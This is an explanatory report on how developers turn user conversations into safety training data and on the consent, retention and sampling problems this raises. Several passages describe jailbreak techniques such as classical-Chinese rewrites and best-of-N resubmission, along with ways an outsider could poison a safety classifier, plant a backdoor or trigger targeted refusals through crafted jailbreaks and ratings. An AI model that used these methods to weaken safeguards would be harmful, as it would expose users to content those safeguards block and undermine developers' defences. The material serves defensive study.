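# Using production user traffic as safety training data, and how attackers can influence it

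## How user conversations become safety training data

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text, some of which comes from their users. Developers log *production traffic*, meaning the prompts, replies, ratings and reports that a deployed system receives and produces in real use, and use part of it for further training. Safety teams are particularly interested in these logs because they include attempts to make the system misbehave, and the successful attempts show what to fix in the next version. But training on these attempts means that attackers write part of the training data, and some of them want to make the next version worse.

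There are two main defences against harmful requests. *Safety tuning* is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, or otherwise handle them properly, without refusing harmless ones. A *safety classifier*, which engineers often call a guardrail, is a separate, usually much smaller model that labels prompts or replies as allowed or harmful. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a model to do what its safety tuning is meant to prevent. If there is a classifier, the jailbreak has to get past that too.

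### One jailbreak, from log to new release

The fullest public account of the loop comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safety classifier to businesses running chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the company has updated that classifier since April 2026.

Suppose a user rewrites a forbidden request in classical Chinese, one of the techniques that got past Sangfor's product that spring. The classifier's training data contains little text in that style, so the classifier lets the request through. Sangfor's in-house defenders try to catch such misses by collecting new techniques from customers' feedback, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Software also searches live traffic for harmful subjects that nobody has named yet. It looks for conversations far in meaning from anything in the training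 set and alerts the defenders once a cluster of them reaches 30. A *flagged conversation* is one that an automated system, a user or a reviewer has marked as a possible violation.

A person then decides whether the flag is right. This takes Sangfor about two hours per threat, including writing a description and gathering at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write roughly 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Automated checks test the labels, and a filter keeps the examples that are hard for the current classifier plus a share of the easy ones. The company retrains the classifier on everything kept from this and earlier rounds, and releases it if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any old one. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Over two months, the process handled 14 of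 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, was returned to staff.

The training set need not include the user's own words. For a new jailbreak technique, the models infer the style from the examples and apply it to requests that Sangfor already had, so the attacker still influences the data.

Releasing a safeguard starts the next round of data collection. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just launched. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An Anthropic spokesperson, discussing another of the model's safeguards, had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more such errors as the company adapted its classifiers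 to new threats. Programmers who are blocked reword their requests or complain, while attackers look for wording that still works, and both groups add new traffic to the logs.

### What the traffic trains

Sangfor's loop changes only a classifier. Developers can also use traffic to change the model's own refusals or to build a reward signal from ratings. These uses draw on different parts of the logs.

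To change what a model refuses, a developer needs prompts that the model handled badly, such as jailbreaks it obeyed or innocent questions it refused, and a better reply to each. These prompts can come from other models as well as users. OpenAI credits robustness training for much of the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The training attacks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came from other models built to attack.

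A safety classifier needs harmful examples, which can come from flagged user conversations, and harmless ones, which can come from ordinary conversations. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested catching a few successful jailbreaks after the fact and retraining a classifier on expanded versions of them. Their harmless examples came from WildChat, a public collection of queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. Developers can also create training data without using user conversations. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules and developed new training data from them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions no user conversations as a source.

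Developers use ratings to compute a *reward signal*, a score for how good a reply is, and then train the model further to raise that score. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) built a reward signal for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 by combining users' thumbs up and thumbs down with the judgements of paid reviewers.

The effect of a bad example depends on what it is used to train. A corrupted classifier blocks or admits the wrong requests, but its owner can replace it in a day or so. A corrupted reward signal can change how the model answers on subjects unrelated to safety, and that change becomes part of a large model that is expensive to retrain.

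Developers also use traffic to test models, which is different from training on it. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" are conversations representative of difficult cases in real use, chosen because existing models did not yet answer them well. OpenAI runs them with the outer safeguards switched off so that the score reflects the model alone. This shows that OpenAI uses user conversations to measure safety, but it isn't evidence that the company trains on the same ones. It would have good reason not to, since a model can do well on an example simply because it has seen it before. Ming and colleagues guard against this by setting aside the examples that start each round before they draw a test set from live traffic.

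### Why developers want real attempts

Most companies pay people to invent attacks. Xu and colleagues argue that paid workers choose different topics from real users, so a system trained only on their conversations may fail once the public uses it. When Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the open web in 2022, about 30% of participants held conversations that a classifier counted as adversarial or toxic, a mix few designers would have invented for a test population. The threshold was loose (more than 5% of messages flagged), and the team calls the split relatively arbitrary.

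Sangfor trained its starting classifier on about 200,000 records, most of them made by its own security staff. The classifier scored 86 and 94 out of 100 on two public benchmarks, Aegis and S-Eval. On live traffic, it scored 22 on prompts that spread misinformation about territorial sovereignty and 52 on requests for help with gambling. These subjects were singled out because such prompts had gotten through, so the comparison exaggerates the general gap. Still, no one could have predicted these weaknesses from the benchmark scores.

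Some attacks are spread across many prompts, so a reviewer who sees only one may see little sign of the attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits the same request with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through.

### Error rates, poisoning and backdoors

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier wrongly marks as harmful. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful inputs that it wrongly lets through. Take an invented day of 10,000 prompts:

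| | Marked harmful | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |

The false negative rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false positive rate is 196 out of 9,800, or 2%. Even at that low rate, more than half of the 376 flagged prompts are harmless, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones. A team that trained its next classifier on these flags without checking them would train it to repeat the same mistakes.

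Classifiers can miss harmful prompts or wrongly flag harmless ones. Sangfor's starting version missed 57% of harmful gambling prompts and flagged 18% of harmless ones. On role-play prompts, which place a request in a fictional scene, it missed under 3% of the harmful ones but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After retraining, Ming and colleagues measured all four error rates at below 2.5%.

*Poisoning* means deliberately placing examples or ratings in training data to change what the trained system does. It can raise either error rate across all kinds of input, which a developer has a fair chance of noticing. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, a flaw that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, such as a particular name or topic. Backdoors are harder to find because both error rates can look normal on test prompts without that feature.

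### What an outsider can and cannot control

Much of the research on poisoning assumes an attacker with more control over training than a chatbot user has. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case as one in which the attacker inserts a feature into some training examples and also changes their labels. In other studies, the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. A chatbot user cannot change the labels or the training procedure.

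Such a person does choose the text of the prompts, the ratings, the reports, and how many accounts to send them from. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker could use these choices against a classifier that learns from caught jailbreaks. The attacker may rewrite a jailbreak in any way, as long as a separate judging model still rates it as harmful and as pursuing its original goal, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to collect it. The attacker cannot change the labels or the harmless examples.

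The developer also decides how to categorize requests. Anthropic, for instance, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and trains its classifiers to tell them apart. Outsiders can submit suspected jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but a submission does not change the categories. An attacker also does not choose which examples pass the filters before training. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that earlier poisoning studies mostly assumed that poisoned examples would go straight into the training set, which makes the attacker's job look easier than it is.

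Two of these limits do not always hold. A user's rating is itself a label, so unless the developer checks it against another judgement, the user has written both the prompt and the label. Users can't change the harmless half of the data when it comes from a fixed collection such as WildChat, but they write some of it if the developer refreshes it from current traffic.

Attackers may want to let harmful content through, either generally or with a backdoor that only they know how to use. They may also want to block harmless use, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this. A classifier with a high false positive rate is impossible to deploy, so its owner may have to loosen it and miss more real attacks. Or the attacker may want to trigger refusals on one subject, such as molecular biology, or on one competitor's name, and the provider is less likely to notice the narrower the target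 is. Finally, attackers may want to change what the model says, such as its tone or its opinion of a product or a politician. They would naturally use ratings for this, since a classifier only allows or blocks.

Some of these aims require more accounts than others. A user with one account can submit only a few ratings, but a single well-made jailbreak can become the template for many training examples. A coordinated group, or one person running many accounts, can also shift rating totals. In the BlenderBot 3 data, users marked only 2,272 of about 2.7 million replies as inappropriate. A few dozen people could have matched that number in about a day.

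Most distortion happens without an attacker. Reviewers paid by Xu and colleagues judged 45.8% of those 2,272 replies to be good. Some users may have been playing tricks, while others presumably pressed the wrong button, disliked a correct answer or had a different idea of what is inappropriate. Mistaken and malicious ratings look the same in the training data.

### How little developers publish

Sangfor's openness is unusual. The largest developers disclose that user data may enter training, but little about how they use it. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for this summary requires them to disclose whether they trained on user interactions, the types of data involved (text or images, for example) and the products the data came from.

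OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats that users submit through thumbs and feedback buttons or otherwise allow the company to use. Anthropic lists conversations flagged for violating its usage policy, the category that matters most for safety training, only in a separate notice. Neither summary specifies how many conversations are flagged, who labels them, whether they are used to train the model or a classifier, or how much data can come from one account.

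Other companies do no better. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, graded 38 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most received a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

Claims about these pipelines therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Anthropic discloses that it may train on flagged chats. Huang and colleagues showed experimentally that an outsider can poison a classifier through the text of jailbreaks alone, but they used their own reconstruction of the method and a classifier that Meta has made public. For now, one can only infer whether the same attack would get past a particular company's reviewers and filters.

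## Deciding which conversations may be used: consent, retention and personal data

A company needs permission both to keep a conversation and to train on it before its safety team can learn from a jailbreak in its logs. Companies often have permission to keep conversations but not to train on them. For example, a provider might store a bank's prompts for 30 days to look for signs of a stolen password, after promising never to train on them. The company's permissions depend mainly on whether the user has a consumer or a business account, and on whether an automated system has flagged the conversation.

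### Consumer and business accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had opted in. It switched to an opt-out policy in September 2025, as Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms.

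Businesses get the opposite default. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), promises not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. For its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

European data protection law helps explain the difference. It distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API. A processor has to follow its customer's instructions, so it can't decide for itself to train on the customer's prompts. When a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider is the processor, and the company has to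 check that provider's terms as well.

Opting out of training doesn't cover conversations that users submit as feedback. *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (Axios, 2024) describes a dialog box warning users that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down let Anthropic train on the conversation. Someone who has switched training off and then clicks thumbs down on a bad answer may therefore have allowed the company to train on the whole conversation.

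### The exception for flagged conversations

Anthropic also keeps the right to use flagged conversations from consumers who have opted out. It has had some form of this exception since at least 2024, but the stated purpose has broadened.

According to Axios, in December 2024 Anthropic could use flagged prompts and replies to improve its abuse detection systems, though not the models themselves. A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from the opt-in period was slightly broader, allowing the company to use flagged conversations to detect violations and enforce its rules, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". That wording fits a safety classifier well, but is hard to read as permission to train the public version of Claude.

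The wording that accompanies the opt-out system is broader. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, quotes Anthropic as saying that, even if a user has opted out, it "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" when it flags a conversation for safety review. The purposes are to detect harmful content, enforce Anthropic's policies or "advance AI safety research".

The older text limited any training to models for one team, whereas "model improvement" in the newer text could include training Claude itself to refuse a request. Safety research is also a much broader purpose than catching violations, and could include studies of how people persuade models or how models behave under pressure. Users have therefore agreed to broader uses of their conversations, though Anthropic may in practice do no more than it did in 2024. The exception applies as soon as the company flags a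 conversation for review, even if a reviewer later finds no violation.

If an automated system flags a business customer's chat, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even when the customer has an arrangement under which the company normally stores nothing. Anthropic also keeps the safety classifier's result to enforce its usage policy, even when it discards the chat. A flag on a consumer account lets Anthropic train on chats it otherwise couldn't, but its promise not to train on business customers' chats without permission has no exception for flagged ones.

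### Two answers in OpenAI's training summary

In its EU training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it trained the model on data from users' interactions with its other services or products, and named ChatGPT and Codex. It ticked "no" for the preceding question, in section 2.4, which covers only data from users' interactions with the model itself, such as their prompts. Read alone, that "no" seems to contradict OpenAI's terms.

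The two answers are consistent because the public had not yet talked to GPT-6 Astra when its training data was collected. OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date, and it put the model on the EU market on September 3. The "yes" presumably refers to earlier conversations with older models in ChatGPT and Codex.

The first answer, "no", could be given for almost any newly trained model, so it reveals very little about whether people's chats were used in training. The "yes" is more informative, although OpenAI says only that it "may" use such interactions. It ticked text, images, audio and video, and did not separate safety training from other training. OpenAI also applies its training data disclosures to later releases of the same model, so the "no" would have to change if it retrained GPT-6 Astra on conversations with GPT-6 Astra.

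AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now covers 80 of these forms, reports that vague answers and missing information are common.

### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

*Zero data retention* is an arrangement under which the provider discards a customer's prompts and replies once it has processed the request. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, and began keeping all their prompts and replies for 30 days. These models were Claude Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats. An organization with zero data retention got an error message when it sent a request to Fable 5, but it could get access by turning on retention for one workspace and leaving it off in the others.

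Anthropic argued that it needed to look across many requests to catch repeated jailbreak attempts, state-sponsored espionage, and campaigns to steal data and demand a ransom. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes use credentials stolen from legitimate businesses, which is difficult to spot without watching for abnormal behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, provides some evidence for this by describing a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organizations, an AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that retains nothing from a request after checking it would have trouble connecting those steps.

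By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open one when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days except flagged conversations and those the law requires it to keep.

Anthropic has since stated the reason for the rule more loosely. The June version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cited "trust and safety purposes", while the current version says Anthropic keeps the data "to support our safety work". The newer phrase could cover research as well as enforcement, though Anthropic has not changed its promise about training.

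Anthropic says that customers generally accepted the security argument, but that many in regulated industries could not use the models on these terms. Before adding a company that stores sensitive data, they had to notify their own clients and update contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might open such material while checking a flag.

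On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a short signal with the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversation, even when the software flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal a decision. However, the law obliges OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for staff to review. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

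Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

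The system reached public beta in November. According to Pogorelec, it works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and will later work through Microsoft. Its warnings contain no prompts or replies. In some cloud versions, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is still the default. Its *Covered Models* page lists six models under the rule, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company added on November 9. A temporary exemption covers only eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) rightly credits pressure from enterprises for the change, but its headline overstates it. It is also unclear how Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged chats, which the company presents as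 applying regardless of a customer's arrangement, fits with a new system designed so that the company keeps no copies.

Both companies were arguing about storing data for detection. Neither asked business customers for permission to train on their data, and Anthropic said explicitly that training was not why it had introduced the 30-day rule.

| Arrangement | Who stores conversations | May the developer train on them? |
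|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, individual users | OpenAI | Yes, subject to the user's settings |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | The customer, if anyone | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude consumer plans | Anthropic | Yes, unless the user opts out; flagged and reported chats either way |
| Claude API, most models | No one by default | Only with the customer's permission |
| Claude API, Mythos-class models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Only with the customer's permission |
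| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No, and this includes classifiers |

Anthropic notes that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under the new arrangements, that reviewer works for the customer, so Anthropic may never learn which flags were wrong. Much business traffic is therefore unavailable for training the next classifier, which leaves gaps in the data.

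### What flagged conversations reveal

Safety teams often most want the conversations that people would least like a stranger to read. Classifiers look for self-harm, sexual content and crime, so they flag people who write about these subjects. Some intend harm, but others want to help a suicidal friend, describe an assault they suffered or write a crime novel. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, more than half of the flagged prompts that staff would read came from people who had done nothing wrong.

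Skipping human review would spare those people embarrassment, but developers who want accurate labels need someone to read the chats. Users may also not realize how long developers can keep a reviewed chat. In 2025, Google told users of its Gemini app that it could keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

Training creates a further risk because language models can *memorize* text and later reproduce it word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 passages that looked likely to be copies. Of these, 604 came from the training data, including dozens that contained people's names or contact details.

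ChatGPT's chat training hid memorized text without removing it, so the model at first seemed to leak much less. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a kind of prompt that made it depart from its usual chat behaviour. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. Memorized personal details appeared in about 17% of the outputs they tested.

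Both experiments show that a model's good behaviour in ordinary use is poor evidence that it hasn't memorized any of its training data. But neither measured how often a model leaks users' conversations, and both tested models that are now old.

Repetition makes memorization much more likely. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This is a particular problem for safety pipelines, which multiply their examples on purpose, more than a hundredfold in Sangfor's case. If an employer's name or an unusual event from one real conversation remains in the rewritten versions, the next classifier may be trained on it hundreds of times.

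How much this matters depends on what the developer trains. A classifier that returns only "allowed" or "harmful" can't reproduce a conversation, although someone who can see its exact scores may be able to guess whether a particular text was in its training set. A chat model writes text for anyone who asks, so it could reproduce parts of a conversation it was trained on. The same flagged conversation is therefore a greater privacy risk when used to train a chat model, which is a good reason to care about the wider wording of Anthropic's exception. Some classifiers are adapted language models that anyone can download, and these may carry more of the chat model's risk.

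### Redaction and deletion

Developers can reduce these risks by redacting the text, which means masking or removing personal details before training. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a tool for this purpose. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but such filtering can miss some personal details.

A filter can find a phone number more easily than it can recognize personal details that reveal who someone is. Suppose a user writes that she is the only surgeon in a small fishing town and that a patient has accused her of malpractice. Masking her name would not hide her identity from anyone who lives there. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer facts such as location and income from Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Anonymizing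 the comments beforehand with a commercial tool made the guesses less accurate but did not stop them.

Personal data is especially hard to redact from safety data. Jailbreaks often use odd spellings, codes or rare languages, and a filter built for ordinary prose may miss a name written that way. Sometimes the personal detail is also what makes the request harmful. Asking for a private person's home address differs from asking for the address of a government office, and a classifier can't learn the difference if the filter has replaced the person and the office with the same blank. Replacing a real person with an invented one of the same kind works better than leaving a blank.

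It is safer still to leave out the user's words, as Sangfor does for new jailbreak techniques. The training set can then include the technique without the user's personal details. Someone still has to read the original conversation, and the developer should check that no such details have carried over.

A conversation is simple to delete before training but difficult to remove afterwards, because erasing it from the logs does not change a model already trained on it. OpenAI lets people request "the removal of verifiable personal data from model outputs", which is narrower than removing it from the model. Anthropic also accepts privacy requests about personal data in its training material. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove the influence of particular examples from a model, but it is hard to prove that none remains. The reliable method is to retrain the model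 without the data.

Developers are unlikely to retrain a model the size of GPT-6 Astra because one person asked them to delete a conversation. But Sangfor retrains its small classifier so often that it could leave a deleted conversation out of the next round. To leave out the examples rewritten from that conversation too, a company would need a record of which conversation each one came from.

### Consent and legitimate interest in EU law

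The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for each use of personal data. Two grounds matter most for AI training. *Consent* means the person has freely agreed to a specific use and can withdraw that agreement as easily as they gave it. *Legitimate interest* lets a company use the data without consent if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and can show that the person's interests do not outweigh that aim. The person can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

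Under the GDPR, an opt-in setting resembles consent, while an opt-out fits legitimate interest. A company that exempts flagged conversations from the opt-out is in effect claiming that safety is compelling enough to override a user's objection. ConductAtlas identifies the GDPR's provisions on legal grounds and the right to object as the ones relevant to Anthropic's exception.

Safety teams can argue that they have a legitimate interest in training on user conversations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that companies could rely on this legal basis to develop AI models. Its examples of possible legitimate interests included detecting fraud and improving the detection of threats to information systems. But the company must still need the personal data, which is hard to argue if invented or rewritten examples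 would train the classifier just as well. The Board also warned that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to delete unlawfully used data or even the model itself.

The law is stricter about information on health, sex life, religion and political opinions. Legitimate interest alone does not allow a company to use it; the company must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent. Many flagged conversations contain such information. They may also describe people other than the user. A woman who asks for help with a suicidal brother can agree to share her own words, but her brother has had no chance to agree to the use of information about him.

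### Should an opt-out cover flagged conversations?

The main argument for an exception is that careful attackers would otherwise opt out to keep their jailbreaks from the safety team, which would then learn only from careless ones. Other people would be harmed when the same jailbreaks worked again. Banks, similarly, do not let customers opt out of fraud checks. The exception gives little extra help to anyone who wants to poison the data, since they can already leave training switched on.

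This is a strong argument for letting the safety team study the conversation, but a weaker one for training on the text, because once the team understands a technique, it can often write its own examples, as Sangfor does.

Opponents can point out that an automated flag does not prove misuse. Many flagged users have done nothing wrong, and those who opted out have clearly refused consent. The term "AI safety research" is also vague enough to cover much work that does not involve catching attackers. If people learn that a conversation about self-harm may be read by a reviewer and then used for training, some may decide not to ask for help.

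A narrower exception would keep most of the benefit. A developer could limit it to conversations whose flags a reviewer has confirmed, use them only for safety classifiers, and train on rewritten examples instead of the originals. Anthropic's older wording, which referred to models for the Trust and Safety team, was closer to this than its newer wording. Even then, reviewers would sometimes read the private conversations of innocent people who had opted out, because they can't tell that a flag is false without reading the conversation.

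## Choosing and labelling examples from the logs: what the data leaves out

Even after a developer excludes the conversations it isn't allowed to use, it can have far more left than its staff could read, and few of them are attacks. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 0.017% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats. A reviewer choosing prompts at random would have to read nearly 6,000, on average, to find one. Reading only the prompts that the current classifier has flagged is much quicker.

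Choosing examples from conversations that a classifier has flagged introduces *selection bias*, meaning that the examples differ systematically from the cases one wants to learn about. They include many of the attacks the classifier already catches and very few of those it misses.

### A log of a million conversations

In a hypothetical log of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 are attacks. Of these, 900 use a known technique, which the classifier catches 90% of the time, and 100 use a new technique, which it catches 5% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless conversations.

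| | In the log | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| New attacks | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,810 | 994,190 |

Reviewers who read all 5,810 flagged conversations will find 815 attacks, or about 14%. Only five of these attacks (0.6%) use the new technique, although it accounts for 10% of attacks in real traffic. The next classifier trained on these examples could miss all five and still catch more than 99% of the attacks in its training set, leaving very little error for training to correct.

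Testing on the same data hides the problem because the set contains only attacks the classifier caught. The current version would score 100%, though it misses 18.5% of all attacks and 95% of the new ones. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in fields such as criminal justice, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

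### The selective labels problem

This difficulty is an instance of the *selective labels problem*, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation, medical testing, hiring and credit among the affected fields.

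Reviewers can still read unflagged conversations if the developer has kept them. This gives safety teams an advantage over courts, which can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Statisticians often correct for uneven labelling with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each labelled example more heavily the less likely it was to get a label:

weight of example *i* = 1 / P(labelled | *xᵢ*)

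Here *xᵢ* stands for the known features of the example. In the invented log, the weight is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a known attack and 1/0.05, or 20, for a new one. The 810 known attacks then count as 900 and the five new ones as 100, which are the true numbers.

The correction works this neatly only because the example supplies the 5%. A real team doesn't know how often its classifier catches a technique the team has never seen. Chance also has a large effect on counts this small. The same classifier might catch two new attacks in one log and nine in the next, which would move the estimate from 40 to 180. Training would also count anything peculiar to those few conversations, such as one user's favourite phrase, 20 times.

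If the classifier never catches a technique, there are no examples of it to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that this is normal under selective labels, because decision-makers consistently rule out the cases that look easy to them. They studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where the records show what later happened to a child only if a call worker chose to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on the investigated calls predicted poorly for calls that workers had confidently dismissed. This problem appeared only when the researchers included dismissed calls in the test. They found little difference in the real records.

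The researchers' solution was to trust the call workers' judgment and label a kind of call as low risk if workers almost never investigated it. This is reasonable when the workers are experienced, but a safety team that did the same with its classifier would label as harmless everything the classifier confidently lets through. That would include attacks whose wording was chosen to get past the classifier.

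Retraining on selected data can increase the error. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the one that full data would produce, even if the population never changes. In their extreme example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only the 10% who share some trait. A model trained on all applicants would give the trait no weight, while one trained only on accepted applicants gives it the maximum possible weight.

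As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues train a model against the worst case within a plausible range for each missing label. The distance between this model and the right one has an upper limit, which shrinks as more cases get labels or the range narrows. This gives safety teams a reason to read some unflagged conversations, even when most turn out to be harmless.

### Users who are missing from the log

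Developers can't sample conversations from customers with zero data retention, and training sets mostly exclude users who have opted out of training. For example, the real voice conversations used for tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) come only from users who chose to share their audio. Weighting the data can't correct for the missing users without a further assumption, such as that people who share their recordings attack the model in the same ways as people who don't.

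Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, get no logs from those copies. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also lack data, because an attacker can practise on a downloaded model and try only the finished jailbreak on the company's service. The company's log then contains the last attempt but none of the failures that led to it.

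User reports don't fill the gap, because someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, where some users do not report content they were looking for. The share of views that went to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

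Other groups appear in the logs but make up little of the traffic. Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in languages other than English, because the vast majority of the company's traffic was in English. Markov and colleagues had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the invented log, an audit of 10,000 would find about two of the 185 missed attacks, and about one would use the new technique. The audit would have a 38% chance of finding no example of the new technique. At a minute per conversation, it would take one reviewer about four working weeks.

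So few examples make a poor training set. Sangfor wants at least 30 examples of a threat before it generates training data, and a team reading conversations at random would have to read about 314,000 to expect that many. The estimate of how many attacks the classifier misses would also be rough. If the team found two attacks in 10,000 conversations, the whole unflagged log could plausibly contain anywhere from about 25 to 700.

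A random audit doesn't depend on guessing what an attack looks like, so an attack designed to look harmless is as likely to be selected as any other. Cheaper methods all lose some of this advantage.

### Sampling by score

Classifiers usually give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. A team can read more of the conversations that scored just below it, and then correct for having done so. If *pᵢ* is the probability of choosing conversation *i* for review, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the reviewer finds an attack and 0 otherwise, then

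estimated number of attacks = Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*

where the sum runs over the conversations that reviewers read. Dividing by the total number of conversations gives the attack rate. Unlike the chance that a classifier catches an unknown technique, these probabilities are known, because the team sets them.

Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations are near misses, and that they contain 120 of the 185 missed attacks, including 35 that use the new technique. If reviewers read 8,000 near misses and 2,000 of the other 974,190 conversations, they find about 48 attacks, of which 14 use the new technique. This takes the same effort as the random audit.

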